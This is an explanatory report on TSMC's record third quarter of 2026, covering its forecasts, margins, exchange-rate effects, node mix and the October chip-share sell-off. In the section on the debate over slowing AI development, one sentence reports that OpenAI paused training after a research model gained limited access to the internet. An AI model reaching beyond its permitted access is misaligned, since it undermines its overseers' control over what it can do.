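# TSMC's record third quarter of 2026 and its forecast of up to 61% sales growth

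## What TSMC makes and how its results are read

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It manufactures chips that other companies design, including most of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. On 15 October 2026 it reported record sales for July to September, forecast even higher sales for the last quarter of the year, and said that customers wanted more chips than it could make. People far outside the chip industry now read TSMC's accounts because few public numbers track spending on AI hardware as regularly as its sales do. The accounts are easy to misread because the growth figures come in two currencies and the sales category that contains AI chips also contains laptop processors.

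### A factory for other companies' designs

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It started in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 with a promise never to sell chips under its own name, and its 2025 annual report still presents that promise as the foundation of customers' trust. A designer can hand over its plans without helping a competitor, so companies such as Nvidia and AMD could grow large without owning a factory. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of its revenue.

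Two customers are far larger than TSMC's others. TSMC discloses the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total, but doesn't name the customer. Customer A paid it 727 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) in 2025, which was 19% of revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. Customer B's payments grew by only about 3%, and its share fell from 22% to 17%. The press takes A to be Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and B to be Apple. A Taiwan News report, posted on an industry forum by user nl (2026), cites an earlier statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia was now TSMC's top customer.

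An AI accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google (with its TPUs), Amazon and AMD also design their own. These companies compete, but nearly all depend on TSMC's factories. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's supply of AI chips, traces the computing parts of accelerators to TSMC's wafers. In July 2026, an analyst asked how demand would divide between GPUs, custom accelerators and ordinary processors. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a split and said "all of them are in TSMC", according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

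Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips, but customers don't spread their orders, partly because of TSMC's scale. It spent nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Chip designers also can't move a finished design from one foundry to another. They have to learn one manufacturer's process, make test chips on it and then prepare capacity with that manufacturer, which Wei put at about five years. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, and an analyst on the same call remarked that several US companies were apparently talking to Samsung and Intel. But if five years is even roughly right, those talks could do little to change who made the accelerators of 2026.

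### Nodes and packaging

Chips start out as patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon that the factory later cuts into pieces called dies. Each generation of the manufacturing technology is called a process node. TSMC names its nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, or 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and so on, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The next full step after N2 is A14 (1.4-nanometre), which TSMC plans to produce in volume in 2028. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10 to 15% faster than N2 chips on the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. The power saving is valuable to data centres that are short of electricity.

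TSMC groups its nodes into families, so it counts N4, an improved N5, under 5-nanometre. AI accelerators do not always use the newest node. In January 2026, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturing*, Nvidia was still using N4 for its accelerators, while the largest 3-nanometre customers were presumably Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek. TSMC's "advanced technologies" include all nodes from 7-nanometre down, some of them several years old. These nodes brought in 74% of wafer revenue in 2025.

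A large accelerator also needs advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of fast memory into a single unit so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC's main packaging technology for AI chips is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and demand for it has surged since 2023. Packaging has its own production lines and capacity limits, so a designer with plenty of finished wafers still can't sell accelerators without packaging capacity and memory.

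### From a cloud budget to a working data centre

The money starts with cloud companies, the large data-centre operators such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. They normally order accelerators from a designer such as Nvidia, or develop their own, as Google does with its TPUs in partnership with the chip company Broadcom, rather than buying from TSMC. TSMC therefore calls them its customers' customers. They now have more direct contact with TSMC, though. In SemiWiki's text of TSMC's January 2026 call, the company describes many of them "reaching out directly to request the capacity".

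The designer then orders wafers and packaging. In a shortage, it may have to place non-cancellable orders more than a year before it needs the chips.

Making a wafer takes months because the factory builds up the circuit in a very long series of steps. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, once estimated about three months for N5 and well over that for N3, whose wafers need more passes through the lithography machines that print the pattern. The chips are then packaged. To convert chip sales into factory output, Epoch AI's model counts back 12 weeks from a chip's sale for the logic wafers and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. The true figures must vary from chip to chip, but these assumptions put TSMC's work on an accelerator roughly a quarter before the designer's own sale.

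TSMC's revenue from a new process lags behind production. N2 entered volume production in 2025, yet heise online found no sign of it in the accounts that TSMC published in January 2026. It made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Part of the delay comes from the time a new factory takes to increase output, and part from unfinished wafers, which count as inventory until TSMC can sell them. At the end of June 2026, TSMC held 87 days' worth of inventory, 7 more than three months before, and it named the N2 start-up as the main reason for the increase.

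After packaging, manufacturers mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks. The Taiwanese company Foxconn is the largest maker of Nvidia's servers. The racks then need a building, power, cooling and a network. Futurum Group (2026) surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data-centre chips. Among those who buy computing equipment, 61.8% reported four months or more between buying a new accelerator cluster and getting the first useful output from it, and 6.2% reported less than two months. On these figures, a wafer that Epoch AI would date to January goes into an accelerator that its designer sells in April, and most buyers get the first useful output in August or later.

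So TSMC's revenue in any quarter reflects decisions that cloud companies made well before it, and it comes before the computing power that those decisions pay for. If the cloud companies cut their budgets tomorrow, TSMC's sales could keep rising for some time. Nor can we tell from a record quarter whether the chips have been switched on. When an analyst raised this concern with Wei in July, he replied that TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, down to buildings and racks, to make sure its chips did not end up in storage. It is hard to judge how well a supplier can check this from outside.

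Capacity takes the longest to change. TSMC estimates that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production, so supply in 2026 depends largely on forecasts from around 2021.

### High-performance computing is wider than AI

TSMC's quarterly sales breakdown has no separate category for AI. The closest is high-performance computing (HPC), which includes AI accelerators, server and PC processors, graphics cards for games, and networking chips. It also includes Apple's Mac processors, as Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* points out, but not Apple's phone chips.

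HPC made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage, TSMC said in January 2026, or about a third of the HPC share. The accelerator figure probably understates AI's share, since AI data centres also buy processors and networking chips that TSMC does not count as accelerators. AI's actual share is somewhere between the two figures, but TSMC does not publish enough to calculate it.

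Changes in HPC's share of revenue are a better guide to AI demand than the share itself. HPC had risen to 66% of revenue by the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had forecast that PC shipments would fall that year and server shipments would grow, so AI probably accounts for most of the rise.

### Margin, utilisation and capital spending

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. In 2025, on the figures in the accounts of TSMC, revenue was NT$3,809 billion and the cost of making the goods NT$1,528 billion. That leaves NT$2,281 billion, a gross margin of 59.9%. (Operating margin, which appears beside it in most reports, also deducts research, sales and administration.)

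Much of a chip factory's cost is machinery, which costs about the same whether it runs or stands idle. Gross margin therefore depends heavily on utilisation, the share of capacity in use. In 2023, SemiAnalysis described how orders fell, N7 lines stood partly idle, and TSMC's revenue and margin both dropped. In the second quarter of 2026, higher utilisation helped raise gross margin to 67.7%.

A new node or a new plant in a costlier country lowers gross margin at first, because the expenses come before the output. TSMC calls this margin dilution. In July 2026 it expected the N2 start-up alone to take 3 to 4 percentage points off gross margin in the second half of the year. A falling margin can therefore be a by-product of strong demand, and whether it is a warning depends on the cause.

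Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on factories and equipment. In news about AI, the term can refer to spending by cloud companies or by TSMC itself. Cloud companies buy data centres and the chips inside them, so some of their capital spending reaches TSMC as revenue and is a sign of current demand. TSMC buys plants and machines to make chips it hopes to sell in later years, so its capital spending reflects how much demand it expects.

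### The reporting calendar

Companies listed in Taiwan publish their sales every month, on or about the 10th (박, 2026). TSMC reports these figures in NT$. On 10 September 2026, it announced August sales of NT$514.81 billion (TSMC, 2026), and it published the September figure on 8 October.

TSMC publishes its revenue in NT$ every month, so readers can add up the quarterly total about a week before the full accounts appear. Reuters routinely does this. *TSMC posts forecast-beating Q3 revenue surge on AI boom*, by Blanchard and Hung, for example, gave the total for the third quarter of 2025 before the results came out. The full results add the profit, the breakdown of sales by node and category, and the forecast.

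TSMC publishes its quarterly accounts in the middle of the month after each quarter ends and holds a call with analysts the same day. In 2026 the dates were 15 January, 16 April, 16 July and 15 October. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, goes through the quarter and then gives guidance, the range the company expects for its next results. Wei speaks about demand and technology, and analysts ask questions. Much of what outsiders know about TSMC's view of AI comes from the answers, which are less guarded than the prepared remarks.

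TSMC gives revenue guidance only in US dollars. In July 2026 it forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion and said the midpoint would mean 37% growth from a year earlier. Headlines often use the top of a forecast range instead, which gives a higher growth percentage.

Growth can be measured against the same quarter a year earlier or against the previous quarter. If a company sells goods worth 100 in the third quarter of one year, 140 in the second quarter of the next and 147 in the third, its year-over-year growth in that last quarter is 47% (147 against 100) and its quarter-over-quarter growth is 5% (147 against 140). The yearly figure evens out seasonal swings such as the autumn launch of new phones, but it can stay high for several quarters after growth has stopped. The quarterly figure shows a change in direction sooner but is noisier. Monthly sales are noisier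 still. In December 2025, TSMC's sales fell 2.5% from November but were 20.4% higher than in December 2024, according to the company's release in insideHPC's *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%* (2026).

The choice of currency can affect TSMC's growth rate as much as the choice of period. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that revenue for July to September 2026 was 50.9% higher than a year earlier in NT$ and 41.2% higher in US dollars. The figures differ because a US dollar was worth about NT$30 in the 2025 quarter and about NT$32 in the 2026 quarter, so each dollar of sales converted into more Taiwan dollars. The US dollar figure is the better measure of demand because TSMC's customers are mostly American.

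## January to mid-October 2026: rising forecasts and growing doubts

TSMC began 2026 forecasting close to 30% growth in US dollar revenue, and raised that forecast in April and July. Revenue in each quarter was at or above the top of the company's forecast range. From September, though, investors grew more worried about whether AI companies could keep paying for so many chips. In the week before TSMC's October results, chip shares fell steeply in Asia and the United States.

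### A forecast raised twice

On 15 January Wei forecast that TSMC's 2026 revenue would rise by "close to 30%" in US dollars, without giving a range, according to the transcript *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Revenue had grown 35.9% in 2025 to $122 billion, so the forecast implied about $159 billion in 2026 and slightly slower growth. TSMC expected the foundry industry, including packaging and testing, to grow by 14%.

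Wei's main reason was AI. Consumers, companies and governments were all using more AI models, he argued, and the models needed more and more computation, and therefore more leading-edge chips. TSMC also raised its long-range forecast for AI accelerators, and now expected revenue from them to grow by an average of between 55% and 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. At 55% a year, that revenue would grow about ninefold over the period. Wei also named two risks, tariffs and rising component prices, which he expected to hurt mainly consumer devices.

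The January forecast looked cautious even when TSMC issued it. The company's first-quarter guidance of $34.6 billion to $35.8 billion implied growth of 38% at the midpoint. For full-year growth to be 30%, growth would have had to slow to about 28% over the remaining three quarters.

TSMC's first-quarter revenue was $35.9 billion, just above its forecast range and about 41% higher than a year earlier. Gross margin was 66.2%, above the forecast maximum of 65%, mainly because TSMC's factories were fuller than expected and its costs fell. On 16 April Wei raised the full-year growth forecast to "above 30%" (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026, transcript). The increase may have been only a percentage point or two.

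In April, Wei gave a more specific reason than the January one, pointing to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a single query. An agent uses far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than a chatbot does, and each token requires computation. Wei repeated the warning about component prices and named the war in the Middle East as another source of uncertainty.

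Second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, exactly the top of the range. It rose 33.7% from a year earlier in US dollars and 36.0% in NT$ (TSMC, 2026). HPC sales grew by 20% from the first quarter, while smartphone sales fell by 4%. HPC's share of revenue rose from 61% to 66%, which implies that HPC accounted for nearly all of the revenue increase between the two quarters.

Net income rose 77.4% to NT$706.56 billion, much faster than revenue. Part of the increase came from a NT$63 billion gain on selling and revaluing shares in the chipmaker Vanguard, which accounted for NT$2.24 of the NT$27.25 in earnings per share.

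On 16 July Wei raised the full-year forecast by about ten points, to "slightly above 40%". He again gave agentic AI as the reason, this time adding that agents had revived demand for general-purpose processors (CPUs) in AI data centres, alongside accelerators. Nearly all the companies that design CPUs are TSMC's customers. Wei raised the forecast even though TSMC's second-largest market was shrinking, and he described the consumer market as weak because of component prices and the uncertain economy.

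| Date of forecast | Growth forecast for 2026, in US dollars | Revenue this implies | Guidance for the quarter | Revenue in that quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January | close to 30% | about $159 billion | $34.6–35.8 billion (first) | $35.9 billion |
| 16 April | above 30% | more than $159 billion | $39.0–40.2 billion (second) | $40.2 billion |
| 16 July | slightly above 40% | about $171 billion | $44.6–45.8 billion (third) | about $46.7 billion, from monthly sales |

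The July forecast already assumed that sales would keep climbing. TSMC had taken in $76.1 billion in the first half and expected about $45.2 billion in the third quarter. To reach $171 billion for the year, it needed nearly $50 billion in the fourth quarter.

In July an analyst asked Wei whether the January forecast for accelerators still held. He declined to give a new number and said only that growth was stronger than before. He also told analysts, according to LSEG's transcript, that he does not simply add up what customers ask for. Each customer tells him the truth, he said, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are aggressive by profession and every one of them plans to win. If two accelerator designers both expect the same data-centre contract, a foundry that adds up their plans will build capacity for it twice. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate,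 which Wei admitted might be wrong. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

### A good July quarter and a lower share price

The July results beat expectations, though by less than the headline profit suggested. In *TSMC postQ*, Qasim and Tyagi (2026) compared them with the average of analysts' forecasts collected by Visible Alpha, a data service owned by S&P Global. Revenue was modestly above the average forecast, and earnings per share were 12.6% above it. Without the Vanguard gain, earnings per share would have been about 3% above the forecast, assuming that analysts had not already counted the gain.

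The production figures are more informative about demand. TSMC shipped 4.8% more wafers than analysts had forecast, and factory utilisation was 96.6%, about four percentage points higher than they had expected. The average wafer price was lower than forecast, so the surplus came from volume, not from TSMC charging more in a shortage. With utilisation that high, few machines stood idle by the middle of the year, and TSMC's remaining ways to grow were to add capacity, get more output from existing machines and sell more expensive wafers. Revenue from N2 was about half of what analysts had forecast for the quarter because production was still starting up.

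TSMC's shares still fell after the announcement. According to Qasim and Tyagi, investors focused on the larger capital spending budget and the warning that N2 would reduce margins. Analysts raised their forecast for 2026 revenue by 4.1%, to $171.6 billion, but cut their forecast for free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending. Shareholders were concerned about how much it would cost TSMC to supply the chips, though neither they nor the analysts doubted that customers wanted them.

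### Whether AI companies could raise the money

By October the doubts had shifted to the companies that pay for the chips. At a conference held by the bank DBS in Singapore on 12 October, the chief executives of two chip companies argued that the AI industry's next shortage could be of money. Hock Tan of Broadcom said capital might be the biggest constraint, ahead of chips, memory and electricity, according to *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌* (郑, 2026).

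Hock Tan reasoned that physical shortages end when suppliers build more. He thought the memory shortage might end within a year and the wafer shortage in 2028 or 2029, and that new infrastructure would ease the power shortage. More supply would not relieve a shortage of capital and, if anything, would worsen it, because somebody has to finance every extra chip.

Lip-Bu Tan of Intel was more worried about the cost of capital than the amount, and said that AI companies' cost was rising. 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (2026) explains that when bond yields rise, it costs more to finance a data centre and its chips. Such projects may take years to earn anything back, and some that made sense at the old rate no longer do.

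CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, relies heavily on debt. Its unsecured bonds were trading at a yield of 15% by 15 October, according to *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'* (윤, 2026). The US government's ten-year bonds yielded 5.09% on the same day. At 15%, a company that borrows $1 billion owes $150 million a year in interest, about three times what it would owe at the government's rate. The yield on existing bonds is not the rate on a new loan, and lenders usually charge less when they can claim the chips if the borrower fails. But the yield does show how risky investors considered a business that buys accelerators on credit.

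Chip designers had already started helping their customers raise money. In August Nvidia formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. Broadcom was in early talks about $50 billion of debt to pay for custom chips for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. These deals probably show both that plenty of money was available and that some customers could not pay without help. Part of the demand for TSMC's wafers therefore depended on lenders staying willing to lend. Wei said in July that TSMC did not finance its customers' customers.

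Hock Tan's warning is also hard to dismiss as salesmanship, because Broadcom is trying to borrow $50 billion and he has little reason to frighten potential lenders.

Neither man predicted a fall in orders. Hock Tan expected demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, and Lip-Bu Tan thought a marked slowdown unlikely in the next two or three years. Those forecasts are consistent with their warnings if "demand" means what customers want, since a foundry is paid only for what they can afford. Of all the doubts, the one about financing bore most directly on chip orders and could have affected them soonest, because a developer that loses its funding stops buying. It applied less to the largest cloud companies, which can spend their own profits.

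### Whether the spending would earn a return

Hock Tan said many of the investors did not know what they were investing in and compared them to gamblers in a casino. 박 (2026) reported in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"* that he also questioned whether the companies adopting AI were turning their spending into revenue or profit. Tan mentioned OpenAI, whose revenue was growing fast, and 박 took him to mean that growth alone can't show whether such a business works when its models cost so much to develop and run.

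Lip-Bu Tan added that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM cost less per token, were spreading very quickly and were good enough for some uses. 龙 concluded in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告* that this undercuts the assumption that the most expensive systems are bound to dominate, and with it the returns of those who bought the most expensive hardware.

The effect of cheap models on TSMC is less clear. If customers can do the same work with less computation, they need fewer chips for it. But a lower price per token could also lead people to use many more tokens, and Wei's case in April depended on token use growing. Nobody at the Singapore conference offered figures on which effect is larger.

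Investors had also just learned that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made less profit than they expected. Hong Hao, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Lotus Asset Management, named this and US inflation as causes of the selling, in 金融界's *亚洲股市10月15日大幅下挫，韩国交易所启动SIDECAR暂停Kospi程序化卖盘* (2026).

Doubts about returns on data centres could reduce chip demand, but more slowly than a financing squeeze would. A cloud company can spend for years on data centres that earn too little before it cuts its budget, and TSMC's sales would fall only some time after that. A strong quarter at TSMC is therefore weak evidence for or against those doubts.

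### Interest rates, oil and Chinese memory

On 14 October the US government reported that consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year before, up from 3.4% in August and slightly more than the 3.6% that economists had expected. The war in Iran had pushed up the price of fuel. Excluding food and energy, inflation was 2.6%. Investors feared that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates again. Long-term rates were already high. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5.35% earlier in October, its highest since 2002, according to Associated Press' *A tech sell-off drags stocks lower* (2026).

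A rise in interest rates can lower a chip company's share price even if its orders don't change. One reason is that future profits become worth less today. A profit of $100 that is ten years away is worth about $61 today if investors want a return of 5% a year, and about $56 if they want 6%. This affects shares in fast-growing companies most, because much of the profit investors are paying for is far in the future. Higher rates also make bonds a better alternative to shares. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, thought that high yields had drawn international money out of emerging-market shares and into bonds.

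So the fear of higher rates was largely about share prices. Higher rates would affect chip demand only by raising the cost of borrowing, which was part of the same worry about financing.

Two other causes of falling share prices that week had even less to do with TSMC's orders. On 13 October the Taiex, Taipei's main share index, lost nearly 961 points. Dealers attributed the fall to losses in US technology shares after a Houthi attack on an airport in Saudi Arabia had raised oil prices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex plunges 960 points as tech stocks hit by heavy U.S. losses* (2026). Chan (2026) noted in *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off* that Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell in Seoul the same day after reports of progress at CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. CXMT could replace the Korean companies as a supplier of memory for some AI servers.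 If that made memory cheaper, it might even help TSMC, whose customers had been complaining about component prices.

### The debate on slowing AI development

Some developers and researchers argued during the autumn that AI companies should slow down for the sake of safety. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

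Developers train their largest models on very large clusters of accelerator chips, and they have been buying more for each generation. If they agreed to train less often, or to stop at a certain size, they would need fewer chips. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* listed the debate among the causes of the October sell-off, along with returns, financing and interest rates.

This doubt about chip demand had little basis yet. The pause lasted less than two weeks. A company that interrupts a training run keeps its chips and uses them later, and designers had committed to their 2026 wafers long before September. Orders would fall only if several large developers kept to a lasting limit, and even then they would still need computing to serve users, which Wei had stressed in April. The Associated Press and 윤 don't mention the debate in their accounts of the sell-off, which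 suggests that it mattered less to investors than money and rates did.

### The quarterly sales total of 8 October

On 8 October, TSMC published its September sales, which brought its third-quarter total to NT$1.49 trillion, 50% more than a year earlier, according to KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026), a Reuters report. LSEG's combined forecast from 19 analysts was NT$1.46 trillion.

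In US dollars the total was about $46.7 billion, almost $1 billion above the top of TSMC's July guidance. Exchange rates don't explain the excess, because the total is also about $46.7 billion at NT$32 to the dollar, the rate on which TSMC had based its margin guidance.

September sales were NT$511.86 billion, 54.6% more than in September 2025 but slightly less than in August. Subtracting August and September from the third-quarter total leaves about NT$468 billion for July. The drop from August to September is too small to count as a turning point, because monthly sales are noisy.

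On the same day, Samsung projected an operating profit of more than 100 trillion won for the quarter, nearly nine times as much as a year earlier, mainly because of AI demand for memory.

These figures show that customers had not already begun to buy less over the summer. They do not settle Hock Tan's point about whether buyers could raise the money for future data centres, because TSMC's third-quarter revenue came from chips that customers ordered well before anyone was talking about yields of 15%.

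### ASML's outlook of 14 October

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chipmakers order these machines long before they can sell any wafers made with them, so ASML's orders reflect chipmakers' expectations for later years.

On 14 October ASML reported third-quarter revenue of €11.66 billion, 55% more than a year earlier but slightly below the €11.85 billion analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said customers were placing many orders for 2028 and some already wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). ASML planned to raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027, from 65 machines in 2026, but Fouquet said it had become "very clear" that this would not be enough.

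ASML forecast fourth-quarter sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion, with a midpoint about 25% above third-quarter sales, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). It also narrowed its full-year forecast from €43 billion to €45 billion to €44 billion to €45 billion. Chipmakers were spending heavily on upgrades that let their existing machines process more wafers, which would be of little use if those machines were idle. These upgrades contributed the most to the rise in ASML's gross margin.

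Analysts were less positive than the press coverage. JPMorgan's team thought the report contained little information about 2027 or about how much capacity ASML would add in 2028. Jefferies thought investors had widely expected the expansion. It predicted that investors would pay a lower multiple of profits for ASML and its sector from then on, so ASML's shares might not rise even if it sold more machines.

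ASML's outlook is limited evidence about AI for two reasons. First, interest in a machine for 2030 is not yet an order, and a shortage gives chipmakers good reason to claim a place in the queue early. Second, TSMC is ASML's largest customer (陳, 2026, *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？*), so if TSMC had misjudged how many accelerators the cloud companies would buy, ASML's order book would reflect the same mistake. The outlook does show that chipmakers had not grown more cautious by mid-October, after weeks of talk about financing and returns.

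### The sell-off of 15 October

ASML's shares rose about 3% in Amsterdam on the morning of 14 October. The inflation figures came out later that day, and US chip shares dropped. Nvidia lost 3.2% and AMD 5.7%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, fell 4.3%, bringing its loss since 6 October to almost 12%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 1.1%.

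Asian markets followed on 15 October. The Taiex closed down 1,655.96 points, or 3.41%, at 46,969.87, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 3.41%* (2026). It was the index's sixth-largest loss ever in points, but the percentage loss was large but not historic. The Taiex had risen by more than 60% since January, so a given percentage fall took off many more points than it would have then.

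TSMC's shares fell 2%. Since the index that includes them fell by more, the other Taiwanese shares must have done considerably worse on average.

Losses were worst in Seoul, where the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes and the main index, the Kospi, fell 7.6%. SK Hynix closed down 11.06% and Samsung 9.48%, based on the closing prices in 윤, and the Associated Press gives the same figures after rounding. الاقتصادية's *«تي إس إم سي» التايوانية تتوقع نمو الإيرادات 61% في الربع الرابع* (2026) reported that both had fallen by more than 10%, which matches the closing prices only for SK Hynix. In Tokyo, the memory maker Kioxia lost 12.3% and SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, lost 9.3%.

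News reports disagreed about the cause of the falls. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers 6th steepest daily point loss led by tech stocks* (2026) reported that dealers in Taipei blamed fear of a rate rise. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026) also cited inflation, along with growing scepticism about whether AI spending would pay off in the long run. 윤 put competition from Chinese memory makers first. Explanations of a single day's trading are always partly guesswork, but interest rates were probably not the only cause. They affect all shares, yet US chip shares fell four times as far as the broad market. Bond yields had also eased by the morning of 15 October, but the selling in Seoul continued.

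Lorraine Tan, who directs research on Asian shares at Morningstar, thought the main problem was that technology companies might grow more slowly than investors expected. On that view, the shares could fall even while chip demand was growing, if it grew more slowly than investors had priced in.

Memory makers fell the most among chip companies. Lip-Bu Tan had said three days earlier that memory might slow before other chips did, and CXMT threatened the Korean companies, not TSMC. If investors had mainly feared that accelerator orders were about to collapse, TSMC should have fallen about as much as the companies that supply their memory. Even after the bad week, TSMC's shares were up 57% for the year, so investors still expected a great deal of growth when the company published its results that afternoon.

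## The results of 15 October 2026

TSMC published its third-quarter accounts in the early afternoon of 15 October. Investors already knew the revenue from the monthly sales figures, so the new information was the profit, the margins and the breakdown by node and product. Net income was NT$763.06 billion, 68.7% more than a year earlier. 박 counted it as TSMC's sixth quarterly record in a row.

TSMC sold more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its sales from January to September came to NT$3,898.73 billion, according to 黃 (2026) in *台積電營收開獎！9月營收5,118億、年增逾54% 超越Q3財測高標*, compared with NT$3,809 billion for 2025. The margin was narrower in US dollars, at $122.8 billion compared with $122.4 billion.

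### The accounts

| | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change on the quarter | Change on the year | Analysts' forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, NT$ billion | 1,494.24 | 1,270.38 | 989.92 | +17.6% | +50.9% | 1,460 |
| Revenue, US$ billion | 46.72 | 40.20 | 33.10 | +16.2% | +41.2% | – |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 67.7% | 59.5% | −1.3 points | +6.9 points | 66.5% |
| Operating margin | 58.7% | 60.3% | 50.6% | −1.6 points | +8.1 points | – |
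| Net income, NT$ billion | 763.06 | 706.56 | 452.30 | +8.0% | +68.7% | 746.3 |
| Net income as a share of revenue | 51.1% | 55.6% | 45.7% | −4.5 points | +5.4 points | – |
| Earnings per share, NT$ | 29.43 | 27.25 | 17.44 | +8.0% | +68.7% | – |

The revenue and profit forecasts in the table are LSEG's averages. Net income was 2.2% above the average forecast of 16 analysts. *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, by 张, gives a different average of NT$739.5 billion, which net income beat by 3.2%. The gross margin forecast also comes from 张, and TSMC missed it by 0.1 percentage points.

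Gross margin was within TSMC's July forecast range of 65% to 67%, while operating margin was above the top of its range, 58%. The midpoints of the forecast implied that research, sales and administrative costs would be about 9% of revenue, but they were 7.8%, down from 8.9% a year earlier. These costs were a third higher than a year earlier, but revenue had grown faster.

### Why revenue grew by both 51% and 41%

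The two growth rates describe the same sales. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of NT$989.92 billion, or $33.10 billion, for the third quarter of 2025. Dividing one by the other gives the average exchange rate for that quarter:

989.92 ÷ 33.10 = NT$29.91 per dollar

The same division for the third quarter of 2026 gives:

1,494.24 ÷ 46.72 = NT$31.98 per dollar

A dollar of sales was therefore worth 6.9% more in Taiwan dollars than a year before (31.98 ÷ 29.91 = 1.069). Dollar revenue was 1.412 times as high as in the earlier quarter, and multiplying the two gives the growth in NT$:

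1.412 × 1.069 = 1.509, or 50.9%

Adding 41.2% and 6.9% gives only 48.1%. The remaining 2.8 points come from converting the additional dollars TSMC earned in 2026 at the better exchange rate.

At the 2025 exchange rate, the quarter's revenue would have been about NT$1,397 billion. The weaker Taiwan dollar thus added about NT$97 billion, nearly a fifth of the reported increase. It also made profit growth higher in NT$ than in US dollars. TSMC's earnings per American depositary receipt, the form in which its shares trade in New York, rose about 58%, from $2.92 to $4.60, compared with 68.7% in NT$.

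Exchange rates can also make growth look slower in NT$. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue grew 40.8% in US dollars but only 30.3% in NT$. Dollar growth was almost the same a year later, even though NT$ growth rose from 30% to 51%. Maintaining that dollar growth rate required a larger increase in revenue because the base had grown. TSMC added about $9.6 billion of quarterly revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and $13.6 billion in the following year.

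The exchange rate moved much less between the second and third quarters of 2026, from about 31.6 to 32.0, so the quarterly growth rates of 17.6% and 16.2% are close.

### Growth by node

黃 gives the following shares of wafer revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The last column is an estimate of the change in each node's revenue over the year, in US dollars.

| Node | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Estimated change on the year |
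| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 | none reported | 3% | 8% | new |
| N3 | 23% | 30% | 33% | about doubled |
| N5 | 37% | 33% | 28% | about +7% |
| N7 | 14% | 11% | 10% | about flat |
| Older nodes | 26% | 23% | 21% | about +14% |

The estimates assume that wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue. TSMC also earns money from packaging chips and making the masks that carry their patterns. If those sales grew faster than wafer sales, the estimates are slightly too high.

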